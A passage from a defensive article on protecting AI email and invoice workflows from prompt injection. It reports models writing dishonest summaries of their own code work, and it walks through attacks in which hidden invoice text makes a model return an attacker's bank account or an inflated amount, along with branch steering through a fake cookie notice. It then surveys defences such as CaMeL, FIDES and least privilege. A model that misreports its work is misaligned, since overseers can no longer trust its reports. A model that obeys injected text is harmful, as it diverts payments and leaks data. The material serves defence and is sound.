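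Models can also misreport their own work for other reasons. Digital Applied quotes a test of code summaries from the Fable 5 system card, in which 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries and 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's were dishonest. The 65.2% rate suggests that the test was designed to provoke dishonesty, so neither figure applies directly to invoices. The improvement is large, but 4.6% is still too high for a summary to be the only check before a company pays a stranger.

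### Reviewers who always say yes

Approval gates also depend on the reviewer's attention. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a manager who approves everything without reading is right 99.99% of the time. A careful manager who happens to receive no attacks could have the same approval rate, so a company can't use that rate to tell whether the gate works.

Tests of models and detectors don't show whether human approval works either. LLMail-Inject had no human reviewer, and Isbarov and colleagues excluded workflows in which a person approves each run. A company can measure its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless test request with a wrong account number and counting how many they reject. It would need quite a few of these tests, because a team that catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such requests in the long run.

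Asking people for approval less often probably helps more than reminding them to be careful. If a company receives 1,000 invoices a month and only 20 change a supplier's bank details, the workflow could ask a manager for detailed approval of those 20 and automatically pay the rest, up to a fixed amount, to accounts already on file. Ordinary software should compare the bank details with those on file, because if the model decides which payments need approval, an attacker can try to manipulate its output to avoid review.

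The attacker may also try to exhaust the reviewer. Anyone who can email the mailbox can create requests, so a stranger could send a hundred routine ones before the malicious one. Limiting requests from new senders makes this harder, and a sudden increase in requests is a reason to pause the workflow.

### When nobody answers

Every approval step needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond. For payments, it is safest to treat no reply as a refusal. The request expires without any money moving, and the workflow sends a new one to a named deputy, with the same details the first reviewer saw. The worst result is usually a late payment. An n8n workflow continues when the waiting time runs out, so its designer has to build the refusal into the next step.

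If a workflow treated no response as approval, an attacker could send an urgent invoice on a Friday evening and have it paid by Monday. Approval should apply only to the exact action the reviewer saw. If a later email changes the account number or the amount, the workflow has to get approval again.

While a workflow waits for human approval, it should stay in whichever state the company can most easily reverse. A suspicious email that a filter has quarantined should stay in quarantine until an analyst decides whether to release it. If an agent asks whether to close an employee's phishing report, the report should stay open until someone answers. The designer has to work out the right state separately for each action, because refusing is not always the cautious choice.

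## Can a workflow be built so that a fooled model does little harm?

None of these defences stops every attack, so a company has to plan for malicious emails that get through. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and that companies can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. He advises designers to rely mainly on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, instead of only trying to keep hostile text away from the model. He adds that a task may not suit a language model if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

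He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A workflow that had only a stranger's privileges throughout couldn't process even a genuine invoice, as explained earlier. The designer therefore has to split it so that the step that reads strangers' text has almost no privileges and the privileged steps don't follow instructions in that text.

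### Which abilities to combine

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent that lacks one of them is much safer. For example, an agent that reads strangers' mail but can't send anything, load an image or show a link has no way to deliver what it finds. Willison's example of all three is a GitHub connector that let an agent read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests.

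Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft.

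Willison's rule is about stolen data, but an attacker can divert a payment without stealing any. Meta's third property also covers changes, so its rule applies to the original workflow, which reads strangers' text, reaches the accounting system and queues payments. Under Meta's rule, such a workflow needs human approval or another reliable check. Meta admits that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, where approval is disruptive or ineffective, and an unattended invoice mailbox is one such process.

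Counting properties per session can also miss risks that carry over from one session to another. In the earlier supplier notes example, one workflow wrote a stranger's words into a record, and a separate agent read that record before preparing payments. If the agent's designer trusts the company's own records, the agent appears to have only two of the properties.

### Deciding before reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, under which untrusted text that an agent has taken in must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so the six designs they describe all give up some flexibility.

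In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its tool calls when it has seen only the user's request. Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to a manager. The agent plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the manager, before opening the calendar. Hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient. It can still change the body of the email, so the manager may receive a false schedule.

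This would stop the attack on the agent version of the invoice system, in which an attacker forged a note from an auditor requesting a year of correspondence. An agent that had planned only to fetch and record new invoices would have no step for searching the mailbox or sending mail.

The pattern adds no protection to the invoice workflow, because the workflow's plan was already fixed. The attacker left every step in place and changed a value that passed through them. A company therefore needs both of the protections that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text can't change which steps the plan contains, and data-flow security means that it can't manipulate the values those steps use.

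### Reading without acting

The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, so the privileged model can request that an email be sent to "the address in variable 1" without seeing the address.

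Sometimes the privileged model needs information from the text to decide what to do next. The quarantined model may then return only a value of a fixed type, such as a number, a yes or no, or an item from a short list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks through files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate quarantined model examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that is wrongly counted as an invoice, which they could also do by making it look like one, but that file can't affect how any other file is treated.

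Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding a weakness in this pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes leads the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. Because this is a valid email address, it passes a type check, and the privileged model sends the document without seeing the address. The false bank account in the invoice workflow is an example of the same problem.

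### Labels that travel with each value

CaMeL, the system those researchers built, closes this gap by keeping track of where each value came from. It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language, before it has seen any data.
2. A special interpreter runs the program, calling the tools and the quarantined model as needed.
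3. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing which sources it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

In Bob's case, the address comes from notes that an outsider may have influenced. A policy can let the assistant send mail to known addresses and require it to ask the user before sending to any other.

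Microsoft's FIDES, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced, applies the same idea to an agent that plans one step at a time. Each value has a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. If the system derives z from x and y, it combines their labels:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where T ⊔ U = U.

As in the taint tracking described earlier, any untrusted input makes the result untrusted, but FIDES tracks the labels while the agent runs and uses them to block actions. A consequential action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the decision to take it and the arguments that matter are all labelled T.

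This rule would soon block an ordinary agent from taking any consequential action, because the first email it read would make all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES avoids that by hiding untrusted results in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool and remain trusted, but if it reads the contents, its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions from then on.

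A second label records who may read each value. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may receive a summary of both. This limits leaks even when an attacker influences what the agent does.

FIDES can also record a value's type. A policy may then let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text affect an action, since a single bit can hardly carry an instruction.

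Both systems check each action just before it happens. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, added a check of CaMeL's whole program before any tool runs. One of their rules for payments reads

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point of every possible run", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. The company could take the recipient's account from its own records, but it can't fully meet the rule for the amount, because the supplier provides it. At best, the company can compare that amount with what it ordered.

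### Fewer successful attacks, fewer finished tasks

Microsoft tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, after the researchers removed three cases the benchmark had misjudged. With the policies off, 21 still succeeded, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough by itself.

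Without an attack, the protected agent completed 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent, and 59% of office tasks, compared with 75%. Some of this loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused its variables, and a better model helped. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

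Two groups reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), no attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 30% of tasks on GPT-4o mini, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. Both groups were promoting their own defences, and GPT-4o mini is weak at writing programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, describes the loss in performance as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning.

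The choice of policy matters as much as the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a tool that checks an agent's actions from outside the agent. This let the researchers compare two policies on the same tasks. The FIDES policy refuses consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. The researchers' own policy checks where the particular values used in an action came from, and still allows some actions after the agent has read untrusted text. All three rows include AgentDojo's built-in defence.

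| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 5.9 s |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 10.2 s |
| Policy on the origin of values | 0.9% | 62.5% | 7.7 s |

Agents completed almost twice as many tasks under the second policy as under the first, with about the same security. The result suggests that a company should protect the values that determine the harm, such as the recipient of a payment, before restricting everything an agent does after reading an email.

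Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that completion rates make strict designs look worse than they are. Most tests compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that may do anything. In practice, companies often make an unprotected agent ask for approval before every consequential action, while an agent with labels has to ask only when an action would break the policy. They measured the difference on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tested Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model is given the policies and tries to avoid breaking them.

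| Agent | Tasks finished without any approval | Approvals needed for all finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48 |
| Labels and policy checks only | 35.5% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

No people took part in this test. The researchers counted the requests and assumed that a reviewer would answer each one correctly. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a whole email. If the email contains a to-do list with ten items, one answer replaces ten approvals, but a wrong answer releases all ten actions.

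AgentDojo is a limited test of these designs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's messaging tasks, even with its policies off. Those attacks apparently tried to change what the agent did, which a fixed plan already prevents, so they barely test defenses against false values.

The case for these designs rests more on how they work than on their scores, and the protection they give depends on correct labels, sensible policies and complete tracking. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch of the program that runs. If the program leaves a "public" variable unchanged because an account balance is high, the variable keeps that label, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues built an agent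 on a language whose tracking they proved sound with a computer-checked proof. Two of 1,296 attacks on the agent still succeeded, so a proof about the flow of data doesn't rule out every bad outcome.

These methods are starting to move out of simulations. *Flowsh* (2026) brings flow control to the command shell that agents use. Palumbo and colleagues tried FORGE in OpenClaw and in Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, where it stopped the agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. Both trials were the developers' own case studies. They show that such checks can fit into existing products, but not how much work the checks would create in a company's daily use.

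### Rebuilding the invoice mailbox

The hypothetical company can apply these ideas without installing CaMeL or FIDES. Its workflow already has a fixed plan, so it mainly needs to control where the important values come from and what each step's login permits.

The second of these is least privilege, the old principle that each part of a system gets only the permissions its job requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Narrow permissions aren't always enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a system that permits outgoing mail will also let through a plausible email containing stolen data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends using flow labels as well as least privilege.

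In the rebuilt workflow, each step has its own login.

| Step | Who or what carries it out | What the login permits |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the fields | Language model | Nothing. It receives text and returns values |
| Match the invoice | Ordinary software | Reading supplier records and purchase orders |
| Forward the invoice | Ordinary software | Sending mail to a closed list of addresses |
| Queue the payment | Ordinary software | Paying accounts already on file, up to a limit |
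| Change supplier details | Two employees | Editing the supplier record |

The most important change is that the payment step now reads the bank account from the existing supplier record, which no automated step can edit. *SPA* (2026) describes this kind of policy, in which a tool's argument has to come from a trusted source. The model still extracts the account number printed on the invoice, but the software only compares it with the one on file. If the two differ, the workflow holds the invoice for an employee to investigate. A manipulated model can therefore cause a false alarm but can't redirect the money.

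When a supplier changes banks, an employee confirms the new account by phoning a contact the company already knows, at a number on file before the request arrived. A second employee approves the edit. The phone number needs the same protection as the bank account. The original workflow updated the whole supplier record from each invoice, so an attacker could have sent a new phone number in one invoice and a new account number in the next, then answered the confirmation call.

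The forwarding step finds the responsible manager through the purchase order and takes the address from the closed list, so the model never supplies one. A list of internal addresses prevents leaks to outsiders, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a message to a colleague can also do harm, for example by asking them to approve something. The workflow therefore uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to mark the forwarded invoice as mail from outside.

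Every payment waits at least three working days unless an employee checks it and brings it forward. The urgency field no longer affects the schedule. The delay helps only if someone notices a false payment before it is sent. If the chance of anyone noticing is 20% on each working day, and the days are independent, the chance that a false payment stays unnoticed for three days is 0.8³, or about 51%. The workflow should therefore send the manager a daily list of pending payments, which would make people more likely to notice a false one.

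The company also keeps each original email, the model's complete output, and the old and new values of every changed field. With these records, it can cancel a queued payment or restore a supplier record's earlier values. Once the payment run has sent the money, the company may not be able to recover it. Logs can also give early warning of an attack. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, and advises companies to investigate failed tool calls. In this workflow, a series of invoices with unfamiliar account numbers would be a similar sign.

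### The forged bill, sent again

Suppose the attacker sends the same forged cleaning bill and again fools the model, so it returns the attacker's account number and the value "urgent".

The matching step finds the contractor and reads the account number from the supplier record. The theft fails here because the payment step has no input through which it could receive the attacker's number. The comparison then shows that the two numbers differ, so the workflow holds the invoice despite the word "urgent". An employee phones the contractor, who says they didn't send it.

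The attacker could avoid the alarm by having the model return the contractor's usual account number. The company might then pay the contractor £1,840 for a bill the contractor never sent. That is a nuisance, but the attacker gains nothing, and the company can ask for the money back or deduct it from the next bill. Checking bills against the contract's limit of one a month would probably catch the fake one.

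The design also stops a forged bill that openly lists a new account number and contains no prompt injection. It treats the account number on any invoice as an unverified claim, so it doesn't have to establish whether anyone manipulated the model. To get the money, an attacker now has to deceive two employees, take over the contractor's phone line or break into the accounting system some other way, all of which were risks before companies used language models.

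### What the attacker can still choose

The remaining weaknesses lie in the values the workflow has to accept from outside. Suppose the attacker is a real supplier with an account on file. The supplier's PDF shows £1,840, but its hidden text makes the model return £18,400. This passes the checks that the amount is a number, the supplier exists and the account is approved. Only a comparison with the purchase order, or the payment limit, would stop it. If the company accepts deviations of up to 5% to allow for small extras, the supplier can take an extra £92 on each £1,840 bill without triggering either check.

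An outsider can also cause trouble without receiving any money. If they send a forged bill with the number the contractor's next invoice is likely to have, the software could reject the genuine invoice as a duplicate. The contractor would then be paid late, and an employee would have to work out why.

A field's type limits how much information an attacker can put into it. A field with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so an eight-digit account number carries up to about 27 bits and a yes or no carries one. One bit is too little to hold an instruction to the next model, but it can be enough for an attack, such as getting a mail filter to label a malicious message "benign". Designers therefore have to consider what the worst permitted value would do, as well as how many values the field permits.

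Permitted steps can also do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a computer assistant that is only allowed to search for files and move them. Hostile text could get it to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive, even though both commands look harmless.

Agents that operate a computer screen make this problem harder, because they need plans with many branches. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents. A trusted model writes a plan that covers every expected situation, and a second model identifies from the screen which one has occurred. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The researchers then placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The researchers call this attack *branch steering*,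 since every step the agent took was part of the plan.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) confirms that a trusted plan doesn't prevent branch steering, and adds limits to each branch, including permissions that expire when the agent moves to the next. Likewise, if a manager approves an exception for one invoice in the invoice workflow, the permission should end with that invoice.

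### When looser designs are better

Strict designs need people to write the policies and keep them up to date, which CaMeL's developers list among the system's main limitations. Willison, who welcomed CaMeL, says he is nervous about anything that makes ordinary users think about security policies. In the invoice workflow, someone has to set the forwarding list and the payment limit, and update them when managers or contracts change. If the list is out of date, invoices will go to people who have left the company.

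The checks also take working time. If 20 suppliers a month change their bank details and each confirmation call takes 15 minutes, the company spends five hours a month on them. At £30 an hour, that costs £150 a month, or £1,800 a year, so the calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one £1,840 payment from being diverted each year. The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. A small supplier that has just changed banks may need its money that week, and the company may miss discounts for early payment. An extra four seconds of computing time per invoice hardly matters here.

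The same calculation can favour a looser design. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 emails a day into folders, and the mailbox owner can undo a mistake with one click. A strict system that sorted only half of them would leave the owner 500 to sort by hand, which would take almost three hours a day at 20 seconds each. Undoing an attack that put a few emails in the wrong folder would take far less time. A looser design can also suit an agent that researches outside documentation for a programmer, because the agent is of little use if it can't follow the instructions it finds there. If it works on a disposable copy of the code with no credentials or private data, the programmer can discard a bad result.

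An action is easy to undo only if someone notices the mistake in time and nothing else has acted on it. Saving a draft is easy to undo as long as a person reads it before sending. Moving a message to the trash may not be, if the mail program empties the trash after 30 days and the message was a complaint nobody knew about. An action can also become harder to undo when another team changes its workflow. For example, adding a label to a GitHub issue is harmless until someone uses that label to trigger a release.
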